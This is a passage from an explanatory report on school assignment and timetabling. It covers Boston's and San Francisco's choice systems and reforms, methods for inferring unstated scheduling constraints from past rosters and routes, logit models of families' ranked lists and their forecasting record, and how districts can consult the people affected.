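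The evidence for this is good. Dur and colleagues reproduced 98% of the district's real assignments and repeated the main comparison with 500 different lottery draws. They kept families' lists fixed, which is reasonable when the mechanism gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. But families might have listed different schools if the priority had worked, since some may not have bothered to visit or list a popular local school they didn't expect to get into.

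A warning sign had been visible for years, even without a rerun. Neighbourhood children made up only about half of the pupils assigned to popular schools. With half the seats reserved for them and a fair chance at the rest, they should have made up well over half.

Some residents had noticed that something was wrong but could not find the cause. In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino called for children to attend schools closer to home. The district then proposed five plans to restrict choice. Four would have divided the city into between 6 and 23 zones, and the fifth would have abolished choice. More than 3,000 parents gave their views during a year of discussion that included over 70 public meetings. Nobody knew at the start of that debate that the existing neighbourhood priority did so little. When researchers presented this result to the mayor's advisory committee in January 2013, a member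 said it matched anecdotes the committee had heard from parents.

Parents had described the symptom during consultation, but it took someone with the data and the code to explain it. Their complaints would have been a good reason to investigate much earlier.

Once the fault was known, neighbourhood advocates wanted the reserve to work as promised. Supporters of choice wanted to keep the existing order or drop the reserve, since correcting the fault would have taken places from children who lived further away. The district first recommended a compromise that filled half of the reserved seats, then all the open seats, then the other half of the reserved seats. In the K1 data this gave 50.7%, midway between the results of the two simple orders. But in March 2013 Superintendent Carol Johnson proposed abolishing walk-zone priority, because it had not worked as intended and a new system of school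 menus would favour nearby schools in another way.

### Boston's home-based plan

The new system, known as the home-based plan, replaced three large zones. It gave each family a menu of schools based on their address, and they could apply only to those schools. The district first used it during the 2013–14 school year to place elementary and middle school pupils for entry in 2014.

During the 2012 debate, critics warned that smaller menus would shut families in disadvantaged neighbourhoods out of good schools, and one community activist predicted a more segregated system. Researchers at Northeastern University later evaluated the home-based plan and found that it had reduced integration. People had raised this concern in public before the district chose the plan, so the omission was not due to a lack of knowledge.

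It is less clear how much any assignment rule could have done. The economist Mariana Laverde studied Boston applications from 2010 to 2013 and used models to change one factor at a time, according to a Boston College summary. In the models, changing where pupils lived cut the gap between minority and white pupils in the achievement level of their schools by about 50%, while removing the proximity priorities and menu restrictions made almost no difference.

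Part of that is unsurprising, since the main proximity priority hardly worked in those years. Laverde's data also predate the home-based plan and concern access to high-achieving schools, whereas the Northeastern finding concerns integration, so the two are compatible. But they suggest different remedies, because a longer menu does little for a family if distance stops it from using a better school.

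### What San Francisco's system assumed about families

From the 2011–12 school year, families in San Francisco could apply to any elementary school in the city and list as many as they liked. The district gave priority first to siblings of a school's current pupils, then to children from the 20% of census tracts with the lowest test scores, a group it calls CTIP1, and then to children from the school's own attendance area. The district's first stated goal was to reverse racial isolation and stop underserved pupils from being concentrated in the same schools, but by 2018 its Board of Education had concluded that segregation had increased.

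Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, tried to find out why. They compared what the district and the economics literature had promised with what parents experienced, using several kinds of evidence:

- 13 telephone interviews with parents who had applied for elementary schools, held between February and August 2020;
- 128 posts by 83 people with first-hand experience, drawn from 12 discussions on the website Reddit;
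- the lists, assignments and enrolments of all 4,594 kindergarten applicants in 2017, which a journalist had obtained through a public records request;
- district policy documents and a presentation by the district's African American Parent Advisory Council.

They then asked what would have to be true of families for the system to keep its promises.

One assumption was that parents know the schools. A family can express a preference only between schools it has heard of and looked into, and San Francisco had 72 schools. Parents described school tours as close to a full-time job and the district's online information as scattered and inconsistent. Many relied on other parents' opinions or on published test scores, which depend heavily on a school's resources and the families it serves. According to parents on Reddit, better-off families dismissed some good schools because of racial and class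 stereotypes.

Families without the time for this write shorter lists. In 2017, applicants with CTIP1 priority listed 5.5 schools on average and those without it listed 11.6, while white applicants listed 16.5. CTIP1 priority explains part of the gap, because 96% of applicants who had it got their first choice and so had little need for a long list. But it doesn't explain all of it. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues' *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* reports similar gaps in 2018–19, when the median list had 10 programmes for white pupils and 2 for African American pupils. Differences by race and income remained after accounting for CTIP1 eligibility.

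A second assumption was that a family can use any school it is allowed to apply to. One parent without a car recalled a district counsellor suggesting a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. The parent said there was no way to get the child there on a bad day in the rain. Concern about racism could also lead a family to avoid a school that looks excellent on paper. The African American Parent Advisory Council had raised concerns that Black pupils faced racism in racially diverse classrooms.

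The mechanism's inputs include neither condition. A family that is affected by either one takes it into account privately and leaves the school off its list. The mechanism then gives the family its first choice from the remaining schools, and the district records a success. The 96% figure is therefore misleading as a measure of equity. Only 58% of applicants without CTIP1 priority got their first choice, so the underserved group was far ahead on that measure.

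Robertson and colleagues compared schools by the share of third graders who met the state's standard in English. The average was 31.6% at the neighbourhood schools of pupils with CTIP1 priority and 45.0% at the schools where those pupils enrolled. For everyone else it was 57.2%. Choice and priority together seem to have got these children into schools that scored higher than their neighbourhood schools, but still 12 points below those of other pupils. Test scores are a rough measure of what a school offers, as the researchers acknowledge, but the gap is too large to be consistent with the claim that all families had the same opportunities.

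The priority for attendance areas was based on a similar assumption, that each area's school had room for the local children who wanted to attend. But the district had drawn some areas with more children than seats, so priority did not guarantee a place for families near popular schools. Some therefore pressed for a return to neighbourhood schools.

The third assumption behind the system was that parents would trust it. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood how it worked. Assignments depended mostly on lists and priorities, with a lottery only to break ties, but parents called the whole process "the lottery" and many believed it was largely random. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one said. Parents gave each other contradictory advice, some recommending a long list and others a list of only two schools. Parents on Reddit also recommended going to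 the enrolment office in person repeatedly, which is easier for people who can take time off work.

Robertson and colleagues treat this strategizing as a failure of communication because they describe the algorithm as strategy-proof. They were probably wrong about that for the years their application data cover. Allman and colleagues, who worked with the district on its redesign, found that from 2010 to 2018 the district used a modified version of Top Trading Cycles, a method in which families in effect exchange priorities with one another. The district's implementation sometimes let a family gain by misreporting its preferences, and the written description of the algorithm was vague. So parents who suspected in 2017 that others could game the system were right, and reassuring them more clearly would have misled them.

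The district switched to deferred acceptance in 2019 on the Stanford team's advice. That removed the advantage of misreporting, but the 2020 interviews show that distrust continued, and a better algorithm alone doesn't lead people who distrust a form to fill it in honestly.

The study has a serious weakness on equity. It recruited parents through four online parenting groups and interviewed them in English. Of the 12 who gave their background, one was low-income, none was Black, and every household had at least one parent with a bachelor's degree. The application data clearly show that disadvantaged families fared differently, but the interviews do little to explain why, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge. These interviews would not be enough for a district to find the constraints of the families its policy was most meant to help.

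The study also does not show that the algorithm caused the rise in segregation. Neighbourhoods were changing, families' preferences differed by race and income, and nearly 20% of families who took part in public school choice eventually left for private or charter schools. Any of these could have undone the effect of a well-designed mechanism.

### San Francisco's redesign, 2018 to 2026

In December 2018 the San Francisco Board of Education voted unanimously to develop a new assignment system for elementary schools. The board directed staff to look for alternatives and left the existing system in place for the time being, according to the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD, 2018). The redesign had three main goals: diverse schools, places close to home, and predictable outcomes for families.

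Over the next two years the district held 11 committee meetings, 12 community workshops and 4 online information sessions, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy*. It also had the Stanford researchers simulate possible policies with a statistical model of how families choose schools. The researchers built zones by combining the 58 existing attendance areas. Their optimizer searched for the zones with the smallest shortage of seats, subject to limits on travel distance and on how far each zone's mix of pupils could differ from the district's.

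Working with the district revealed conditions the researchers might not have thought to include. The board insisted on contiguous zones that looked compact on a map, even if this made them less diverse or increased travel. The contiguity rule made the zones much harder to compute. Officials also rejected personal menus like Boston's because they thought zones would be easier to explain to families and to update as neighbourhoods changed.

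Allman and colleagues used simulations to quantify the trade-off. They compared the existing system with two alternatives, a policy that combined zones with reserved seats for disadvantaged groups and a redesigned form of citywide choice.

| Measure | Existing system | Zones with reserves | Redesigned citywide choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial minority pupils in mid-to-high-poverty schools | 29% | 11% | Meets diversity targets |
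| Average distance to school | 1.39 miles | 1.29 miles | 1.91 miles |
| Pupils placed in one of their top three programmes | 80% | 59% | Stays high |
| Predictability for families | Low | Better | No improvement |

Zones without reserves would not have improved on the existing system's diversity, because families' choices within a zone would have separated pupils again. These predictions are based on past applications, so they leave out anything those applications did not show. The fall from 80% to 59%, measured against citywide lists, shows the loss of choice, but a family that listed distant schools only because it distrusted its local one might feel that loss differently from one that needed a particular language programme.

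The board approved a zone policy in December 2020. Parents would rank schools only within their own zone, with a possible exception for special education, according to KALW's *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy* (2020). Rachel Norton, who had co-written the 2018 resolution, said in SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* that she expected enrolment to become simpler and more predictable.

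The district planned to start using the zones in 2024–25 but never did. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* that the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits delayed them. In 2026 the board considered small zones again as Option A and dropped them. The two remaining proposals both guaranteed a place at a neighbourhood school. Option B would also have let families apply to other schools across the city. Option C limited further applications to citywide programmes, but extended the guarantee to families who missed the application deadline.

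That last feature addresses one of the barriers in Robertson and colleagues' study, since a family no longer needs time and information to secure a local place. It doesn't help families who want to avoid their local school. In 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants left their attendance-area school off their lists. In 2017, about three-quarters of pupils with CTIP1 priority enrolled outside the CTIP1 tracts.

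On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for Option C. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said Option B would meet their needs, compared with 48% for Option C. Respondents could evidently endorse both, so the figures don't show how many preferred B. At the meeting, parents warned that narrower choice could hurt lower-income families and residents of the city's south-east, where many families bypass nearby schools.

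The board had reasons for overriding the survey. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) reports that Superintendent Maria Su argued neighbourhood schools were necessary to improve quality across the city. Members who voted for the plan said that open choice favours families with the time to navigate it and leaves schools in poorer areas short of pupils and money. If they are right, a survey of what suits each family now would miss the benefit of neighbourhood schools, which depends on other families staying too. That benefit also depends on investment that has not happened yet. Alida Fisher, who voted against the plan, said that no system would succeed unless the district dealt with resources.

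As of early December 2026, San Francisco's choice system is still running and its replacement is unfinished. The board's October vote only set a direction. The final vote is due on 13 April 2027, and the new rules will first apply to pupils who enrol for 2028–29, according to the district announcement quoted in *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026). Current pupils keep their places. Families will still be able to apply for language immersion, K–8 schools (kindergarten to eighth grade) and some special education programmes, according to *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery* (Boehm, 2026). The district has yet to settle the attendance boundaries, the tiebreakers for citywide programmes and the plan for investing in weaker schools.

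*S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that many parents doubt the new system will be an improvement. The head of Coleman Advocates, a local children's organization, asked the board to hold town halls because the survey alone could not show what families need. The district is now organizing workshops, and the sign-up form, SFUSD's *Neighborhood Schools Community Workshop Registration*, promises childcare and interpretation at all of them. These services should bring in some of the people an English-language survey or interview misses.

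The timing may matter more than the format. Families who answered the survey were judging a guaranteed place at a school the district had not yet identified. Maxwell reports that they will probably not learn which school serves their address until spring, so they may have only a few weeks before the April vote to decide whether that school would work for them.

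## Inferring constraints from past schedules and family choices

A district can start looking for unstated constraints before it consults anyone, because its records already show how people behave. Economists call preferences inferred from what people do, rather than what they say, revealed preferences. Past timetables, bus routes and staff rosters show what officials and staff did, including exceptions that nobody explained in writing. Families' ranked lists show which schools they picked from those on offer. Neither kind of record includes the reasons, so they can suggest that a constraint exists but not what it is or whether a new plan should respect it.

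### Listing what a new plan would break

The simplest method is to list what has been true of every past schedule and check which of these patterns the proposed plan would break. Kumar, Teso and De Raedt (2018) automated the first step for staff rosters in *Automating Personnel Rostering by Learning Constraints Using Tensors*. Their program, COUNT-OR, counts many quantities in past rosters and turns the smallest and largest value of each into a candidate constraint.

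The example roster covers four nurses over three days, with three shifts a day. Four nurses work on the first day, three on the second and four on the third, so the program proposes a minimum of three nurses a day and a maximum of four. It then drops the maximum, because a ward with four nurses cannot exceed it. It does the same for the number of days each nurse works, the number of nurses on each shift and the length of each run of working days.

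For a school timetable, an analyst could record the earliest and latest start at each school over the years, the smallest and largest time gap between each pair of schools, and the most pupils ever dismissed onto one street within the same 15 minutes. The analyst could then list the limits that the new plan breaks. An entry such as "These two schools have never finished within 20 minutes of each other, and now they finish together" gives a planner something specific to ask the two principals.

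Most pairs of schools that have never shared a start time will have avoided it by chance. A district with 125 schools has 7,750 pairs. If it randomly reassigned schools each year among three equally sized start-time tiers, any two schools would be in different tiers about two-thirds of the time. The probability of this happening five years in a row is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, so about 1,000 pairs would never have started together. Ten years of data would cut this to about 130.

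Real timetables change much less than that, which makes the problem worse. Most of Boston's start times in 2017 dated from 1990, so nearly every gap between two schools had lasted for years and would appear on the list. A pattern is better evidence if it persisted through a change that could have ended it. If one school's start time moved and its neighbour's moved with it the same year, something probably connects them, but two schools that both kept their times may have no connection.

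Kumar and colleagues tested COUNT-OR on artificial rosters generated from 11 known constraints. With a single example, the learned limits were so tight that they ruled out many acceptable rosters. With about 50 examples, they allowed roughly 90% of acceptable rosters. They never allowed an unacceptable one, but only because COUNT-OR could express every constraint in the test. A district that adopts one timetable a year would need 50 years to collect that many examples, so for start times the learned limits are best treated as a set of questions rather than loaded into the optimizer as they stand.

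### Working backwards from past decisions

Inverse optimization reverses the usual search. It starts with plans that people chose and looks for an objective or constraints that would make those plans best. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) gives a compact formulation. The ordinary problem is to

minimize f(x, θ) over all plans x in X(θ),

where f is the score of a plan, X(θ) is the set of plans that the constraints allow, and θ stands for whatever the analyst doesn't know, such as weights and limits. Given a plan x̂ that people actually chose, the inverse problem is to find a θ for which x̂ is a solution. Many values of θ usually qualify, so the analyst needs some further criterion for choosing among them.

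For example, the objective in the three-school district from earlier was the number of buses plus w for each school-hour moved. Suppose its officials once chose a plan with 10 buses and 2 school-hours of change over one with 9 buses and 4 school-hours. If they were minimizing this objective, then 10 + 2w ≤ 9 + 4w, so w is at least one half. Suppose that in another year they moved one school by an hour to save one bus, so w is at most 1. Together, these choices imply that the officials value avoiding an hour of disruption at between half a bus and one bus, even though they could never have said so themselves.

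Suppose that in a third year the officials refused to move one particular school by an hour, although this would have saved three buses. That decision requires w to be at least 3, which contradicts their second decision. Software that has to fit all three decisions will return some compromise value, but the contradiction is more useful, because it shows that either the officials' priorities changed or the model leaves out something about that school. A phone call could settle which.

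Inferring constraints is riskier than inferring weights. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) warns that an analyst can make any past solution optimal by inferring constraints tailored to it. For example, the constraint "every school keeps its current time" would explain an unchanging timetable but rule out every improvement. Analysts can guard against this by deciding in advance what kinds of constraint to consider and by holding back some past decisions to test the result. The paper also argues for learning from bad solutions as well as good ones. Boston's 2017 timetable is a well-documented bad solution. If a learned model scores it above the timetable it was meant to replace, the model is probably missing what families objected to.

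The method also assumes that past decisions were good. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) describes a looser version that allows for noisy records and decisions that are only approximately optimal. This version can handle small mistakes, but it doesn't help if officials have been making the same mistake every year.

### Tests on truck routes and staff rosters

Bus routes and staff rosters suit these methods better than start times do, because a district produces new ones every week or month and people often adjust them. *Learn-n-Route* (2021) cites earlier research showing that local drivers often prefer routes that don't minimize time or cost. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) used inverse optimization to learn such preferences from thousands of real Amazon delivery routes. Their model's score would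 have placed second among the 48 finalists in a contest to reproduce human drivers' choices. Software can predict drivers' habits fairly well, but its predictions don't explain why a driver avoids a street.

Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, go a step further and put the learned habits into an optimizer. They worked with a Canadian forestry company that runs about 110 trucks between more than 900 forest blocks and 50 mills. Their optimizer minimizes

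(total cost of the trips in the plan) + λ × Σ |x − x̂|,

where the sum covers every possible trip by every truck on every day. For each trip, x is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not, and x̂ is a prediction, learned from past plans, of whether the company's planners would use it. The weight λ sets the cost of departing from their habits. This is close to a change penalty, but it penalizes departures from what planners usually do and not from any one earlier plan.

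The test covered five unwritten rules, such as certain trucks never visiting a certain block, or certain mills taking no deliveries after a certain hour. The predictors were trained on 150 weekly plans and tested on 20 later weeks. Every version of the software followed every rule in every test week, but Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that a large enough λ guarantees this. A more informative measure is how much more the plans cost than those of an optimizer given the rules. Plans from their best version, which combines three kinds of predictor, cost between 0.04% and 1.33% more for single rules and 1.64% more when all five applied together, compared with 1.82% and 2.44% for two earlier methods. The average solving time rose from 10 to 17 minutes.

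These results are good, but the data was unusually clean. The company's planners do not always log their changes, so its real records mix standing rules with responses to road closures and breakdowns. Abdellaoui and colleagues judged those records unusable for learning. Instead, they asked the planners which rules they applied most often, generated plans that obeyed those rules, and tested whether the software could recover them. The planners confirmed that the generated plans were realistic, but the experiment shows only that the software can recover rules people have already stated. To find unstated rules, a district needs records that the forestry company lacked. Dispatchers could pick a reason from a short menu whenever they override a route, such as "Road closed today" or "Never send this bus here".

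Suenaga, Furuta and Ono (2025), in *A Study on Constraint Extraction and Exception Exclusion in Care Worker Scheduling*, used real rosters from a nursing home in Kagoshima, Japan, with about 20 staff. Their software learned from 36 months of rosters and leave requests, then built rosters for another 12 months. It collected every two- to seven-day sequence of shifts each person had worked, the number of shifts of each type people worked in a month, and the number of staff needed on each weekday.

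When the home was short of staff, its manager made schedules that nobody would want to repeat. The software therefore ignores any day when the available staff numbered less than 1.25 times the staff required. It also leaves out anyone who asked for a lot of leave that month, and sequences that rarely occur. Ignoring the days and people affected by shortages reduced the number of learned individual sequences from 5,867 to 4,953. One of the sequences removed was a day shift straight after a night shift.

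The finished rosters broke none of the hard constraints that the manager had named in an interview, whether or not the software removed exceptions. Removing exceptions reduced the number of overlong runs of day shifts. The manager's own rosters had failed to grant about two leave requests a month. The software granted all leave requests, but the researchers had added the rule requiring this by hand.

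The software treated every shift sequence missing from past rosters as forbidden, so in seven of the 12 months it could find no roster until it relaxed some of the constraints it had learned. Any method that learns only from what people did has this weakness, since it can't tell whether a sequence is missing because it would exhaust someone or because it never came up.

The study has three other limitations. Even with three years of data, the researchers had to merge most shift types because there were too few examples of each. They had also drafted the home's past rosters for the manager to revise, so some of the patterns their software learned may have come from those drafts. They judged success against rules from an interview, so the study provides no evidence that the method can find a rule nobody has mentioned. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital*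 (2025) reports that head nurses' unwritten knowledge often emerged only when they judged a generated schedule.

### Need, accident or privilege

Suppose an elementary school has started at 9:30 every year since 1990. Many of its teachers may take their own children to another school first and be unable to arrive earlier. The district may have put the school in the last tier when it first sorted its schools, and not reviewed the decision since. Or the district may have tried twice to change the start time, and well-connected parents stopped it both times. The timetable looks the same in all three cases, but the start time reflects a need in the first, an accident in the second and a privilege in the third.

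Evidence from outside the timetable can help identify accidental patterns. Suenaga and colleagues could recognize shortage days because they had the leave requests as well as the rosters. A district could likewise exclude years when it was short of drivers or when a building was closed for repairs. But an accidental pattern can become a need once people build their lives around it, so a planner who knows how it began may still not know what depends on it now. The Boston father who worked nights and saw his children in the morning depended on a late start, regardless of why the school had one.

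Privilege is harder to detect because those who benefit from it can usually name a real inconvenience. The planner can look for requests that the district refused. If three schools asked to keep a late start and only the richest succeeded, the pattern reflects influence at least as much as need. The planner can also compare the pupils who benefit with the district as a whole. Under Boston's old timetable, white students were the most likely to start between 8:00 and 9:00, and software trained on that timetable would have learned to preserve that pattern.

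Past schedules also do not reveal needs that they never met. If parents at one school spent years asking for a later bus and never got one, the schedules show only that the school had no later bus, and a learning method will treat that as normal. Inferring constraints from officials' decisions can at best recover the conditions that officials chose to respect, so analysts must find the needs of overlooked families some other way.

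### How a model learns from ranked lists

Families' own choices are one such way. The standard tool for analysing them is the logit model, which represents each family as giving every school a score and ranking the schools from the highest score to the lowest. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, write the score that family i gives to a place at school j roughly as

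u_ij = δ_j + β₁x_ij1 + β₂x_ij2 + … + ε_ij.

Here δ_j is the school's general appeal to everyone. Each x is an observable feature of the family and school together, such as the distance between them, and each β is the weight families give that feature. The last term, ε_ij, covers everything else about the pair, and the model treats it as random.

If V_ij is the score without its random part, and the random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability that family i ranks school j first is

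exp(V_ij) ÷ (the sum of exp(V_ik) over every school k open to the family).

If three schools have V equal to 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities of being listed first are 67%, 24% and 9%. Once the first school is chosen, the same formula applied to the other two gives the school with V equal to 1 a 73% chance of being listed second. The family therefore submits the list in that order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. Fitting the model means finding the values of δ and β that make the lists families submitted as probable as possible.

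The fitted weights allow comparisons that families could not easily make on a form. In Boston's 2013 lists, having an older sibling at a school added 2.10 to that school's score. For a white family in an area with a median income of $50,000, each extra mile subtracted about 0.55, so the sibling offset nearly four miles of distance.

These weights may reflect what families can manage as well as what they like, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Pathak and Shi warn that, in their own estimates, some families who appeared to favour schools with more white and Asian pupils may have been responding to a school's reputation, the safety of its neighbourhood or the programmes it offered. A constraint that many families share will distort one of the weights, while one that affects a single family, such as a parent's night shift, ends up in ε and counts as random taste.

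### Thirty families without a car

Suppose 100 families choose between two equally good schools, one a mile away and the other three miles away. Seventy families have cars and don't mind the distance, so they split evenly, with 35 ranking each school first. The other 30 have no car and all rank the nearer school first. The district sees only the totals, 65 for the nearer school and 35 for the other.

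A logit model with distance as its only variable fits these totals exactly if each mile lowers a school's score by 0.31, because 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × 0.31)) = 0.65. Although 70 of the families have no preference about distance and the other 30 have no choice, an analyst would naturally interpret this result as showing that families mildly prefer nearer schools.

The district then offers a free bus to the distant school. The distances haven't changed, so the model still forecasts 35 first choices for that school. But the 30 families can now choose as freely as everyone else, and 15 of them switch. The school gets 50 first choices, 43% more than the district planned for.

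The error could also do harm if the district considered closing the nearer school. The model would assign every family the same small loss for traveling two extra miles, and the savings might seem to justify that loss. It would not show that 30 families would have no school they could reach.

Adding car ownership to the data solves only part of this problem. The model would then estimate a very strong dislike of distance among families without cars, which fits their current choices perfectly but still predicts no response to a bus. A mixed logit, which lets the weight on distance vary from family to family, would fail for the same reason. The analyst has to know that transport is the cause, and could learn this from a neighbourhood that already has a bus or by asking the 30 families.

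### Boston's forecast and what happened

Economists rarely get to check such a model against a real reform. Pathak and Shi did so when Boston replaced its three large school zones with the home-based plan. The city had asked them to forecast the effects of several proposals, and it used their report when choosing a plan. They published their predictions in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) before families applied under the new rules, so they could not adjust the model to fit the outcome.

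The reform removed 16 schools from a typical K1 applicant's options, kept nine and added three. Pathak and Shi fitted their models to earlier lists, simulated the next year's applicants and their choices, and ran the assignment procedure on the results. They predicted three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods: a child's chance of getting into a highly rated school, the average distance to school, and the number of children left without a place.

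For comparison, they used a simple rule that needs no fitting. It assumes that every family prefers schools in a higher quality tier and, within a tier, the nearest one, with some exceptions for siblings, pupils already enrolled and English learners. The table gives the combined error across neighbourhoods, first with the forecast applicants and then with the actual ones. K2 is the year after K1, when schooling becomes compulsory.

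| Outcome and grade | Logit, forecast applicants | Simple rule, forecast applicants | Logit, actual applicants | Simple rule, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a highly rated school, K1 (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| Chance of a highly rated school, K2 (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
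| Children without a place, K1 | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

The logit model predicted clearly better than the simple rule for K1, but for K2 the simple rule did slightly better on two of the three outcomes. The logit model was also overconfident, as its 95% prediction intervals for the number of K2 children without a place contained the true figure in only 14% of neighbourhoods.

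Most of the error came from the forecast of who would apply. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children already in the system to continue into K2, and 2,051 did. They expected 2,196 new K2 applicants and got 1,875. They also expected 31% of K2 applicants to be English learners, but the true share was 15%, partly because another district office had changed the language test. The enrolment staff working with the researchers didn't know about the change. When given the actual applicants, the logit model beat the simple rule on every outcome. Refitting it to the new lists barely helped, which suggests that families' choices followed a similar pattern before and after the reform.

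The errors were large enough to matter for the decision. Pathak and Shi compared eight possible plans, two at a time, on each outcome in each neighbourhood. Since only one plan took effect, their benchmark was a model with the real applicants and new lists. The original approach put the wrong plan ahead in 16% of comparisons. The error rate was 5% with the right applicants and 32% for the simple rule. They conclude that Boston might have picked a different plan with a better forecast of who would apply.

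The model's record on individual families is more relevant to finding unstated constraints. The logit model got the first choice wrong for 54% of K1 applicants, compared with 59% for the simple rule. For K2 applicants, many of whom were already at the school they ranked first, the error rates were 32% and 33%. However, the model predicted each school's share of first choices in a neighbourhood about twice as well as the simple rule for K1. It is therefore reasonable to use the model to plan how many seats a school needs, but it is poor at identifying which families a plan would hurt.

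The test also provides little evidence about what happens when a constraint disappears. Under the new plan, 93% of K1 first choices were for schools that the same family could have listed under the old one. The reform changed which schools families could list but left the circumstances behind their choices largely unchanged. If some families chose nearby schools because they lacked transport, a model that treated those choices as a preference for proximity could have passed this test and still failed when the district added a bus.

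### Mistaken beliefs in New Haven

Boston families submitted their lists under deferred acceptance, which lets them safely rank schools in their true order of preference. New Haven, Connecticut, used a procedure much like the one Boston dropped in 2005, so a family's best list depended on its chances of admission at each school. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) sent interviewers to the homes of 417 families whose children were about to enter high school, to find out whether they knew those chances.

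The interviewers asked families which schools they liked best and what chance of admission they would expect from sample applications. Their estimates differed from the true chances by an average of 37 percentage points. Families overestimated their chances at second choices by an average of 30 points because they didn't realize how much a lower ranking hurt them. Only 3% answered both questions about the rules correctly, but just 5% called the process difficult. Asking families whether the process was easy to use would therefore not have revealed these misunderstandings to a district.

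Of those who applied, 32% put a school other than their favourite first. About half of them made a mistake by doing so, since their favourite would have offered better odds. As a result, Co-op Arts was the favourite of 19% of students but came first on only 11% of applications, while Engineering & Science was the favourite of 11% and came first on 22%.

Kapor and colleagues then estimated what would happen if New Haven switched to deferred acceptance. They found that the switch would benefit the average student as much as cutting 3.9 miles from each trip to school, based on the beliefs that families reported. When they instead assumed that families knew their true chances of admission, as earlier research usually had, the same switch appeared to hurt the average student as much as adding 1.8 miles. The recommendation to the district therefore depended on an assumption that nobody could have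 checked from the lists.

The interviews took place after families had learned their results, so hindsight could have influenced the answers. Kapor and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it. Only 72% of applicants correctly remembered which school they had put first, but excluding the others did not change the findings. The figures in miles depend on the researchers' model of how families choose, but the gap between favourite and first-listed schools does not.

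Mistaken beliefs about admission chances can matter even where families can safely rank schools honestly. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues find that beliefs about admission chances still affect choices by influencing how families search for schools. A family that feels sure of a place has little reason to look further. Parents and staff in Boston told Pathak and Shi that many families listed few schools for this reason. A short list may therefore come from a confident family, from one that can reach only two schools, or from one that had no time to visit more. An analyst who treats every short list as a sign of constraint, or every one as a sign of satisfaction, will be wrong about some families.

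### Whether satisfying preferences is fair

Better data would correct some of these errors, but Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, raise an objection that would remain even if every list were accurate. They argue that when a public body distributes something scarce, satisfying individual preferences as fully as possible can work against justice. They use the case of San Francisco, where they had interviewed parents and studied district policy, to question three assumptions.

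The first is that each family has fixed preferences for the district to collect. In San Francisco, many parents relied on one another's opinions, and better-off white parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools seen as the best. Many had struggled to produce a list at all, yet defended it as the truest statement of their child's interests. Robertson and Salehi worry that treating lists as authoritative encourages this and makes compromise harder.

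They also doubt that a ranked list can express what a family needs. Parents can rank only the schools that exist, and San Francisco parents without a car could not get to some of those because there were no bus routes. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, with places reserved for local children. Parents cannot make that request by ranking existing schools. A family that wants a better local school may submit the same list as a family that is happy with the present one.

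The third assumption is that adding up individual preferences gives a good result for everyone. Robertson and Salehi point out that even if San Francisco could give every child their first choice, its schools would remain heavily segregated by race and income. An optimizer that maximized first-choice assignments would score that outcome as perfect.

Robertson and Salehi accept that families' rankings are still useful evidence, though they say districts should supplement them. They also describe how Matt Kasman, a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a change to San Francisco's priorities in 2014. His simulations showed that placing local children ahead of those from underserved neighbourhoods would slow progress towards equal access, and they helped persuade the district to reject the idea. Pathak and Shi's work also supports using rankings, since their model could forecast who in each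 neighbourhood would gain or lose access to good schools.

The objection is strongest against using rankings as the objective, because every first choice then counts as a success, no matter what limited it. It is much weaker against using rankings to predict how families will respond to a plan, because a forecast can be accurate even if the choices behind it were unfair.

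## Asking the people affected

A district can see from enrolment records that thirty families all chose the nearer of two schools, but it has to ask them to learn that none had a car. Any procedure for getting people to express what they need from a plan is called elicitation. Its success depends more on whom a district asks, what it asks them about and what it does with each answer than on how many people it hears from. Boston heard from about 10,000 people and still published a timetable that ended some elementary schools before 2 p.m.

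### Whom to ask

Planners can find out whom to ask by tracing one school day, from the first bus leaving the depot to the last child getting home, and listing everyone whose help the plan assumes. For new start times, the list includes drivers, aides who ride with disabled pupils, crossing guards, kitchen staff, after-school providers and relatives who collect children. All of them are stakeholders, people who must live with, operate or answer for the plan. A mailing list of parents and teachers is a worse starting point because it leaves out many of them. Drivers and aides are worth asking early because they know which corner a full-size bus cannot turn and how long it takes to secure a wheelchair. Asking them achieves nothing if managers ignore the answers, as they did with staff warnings in Louisville.

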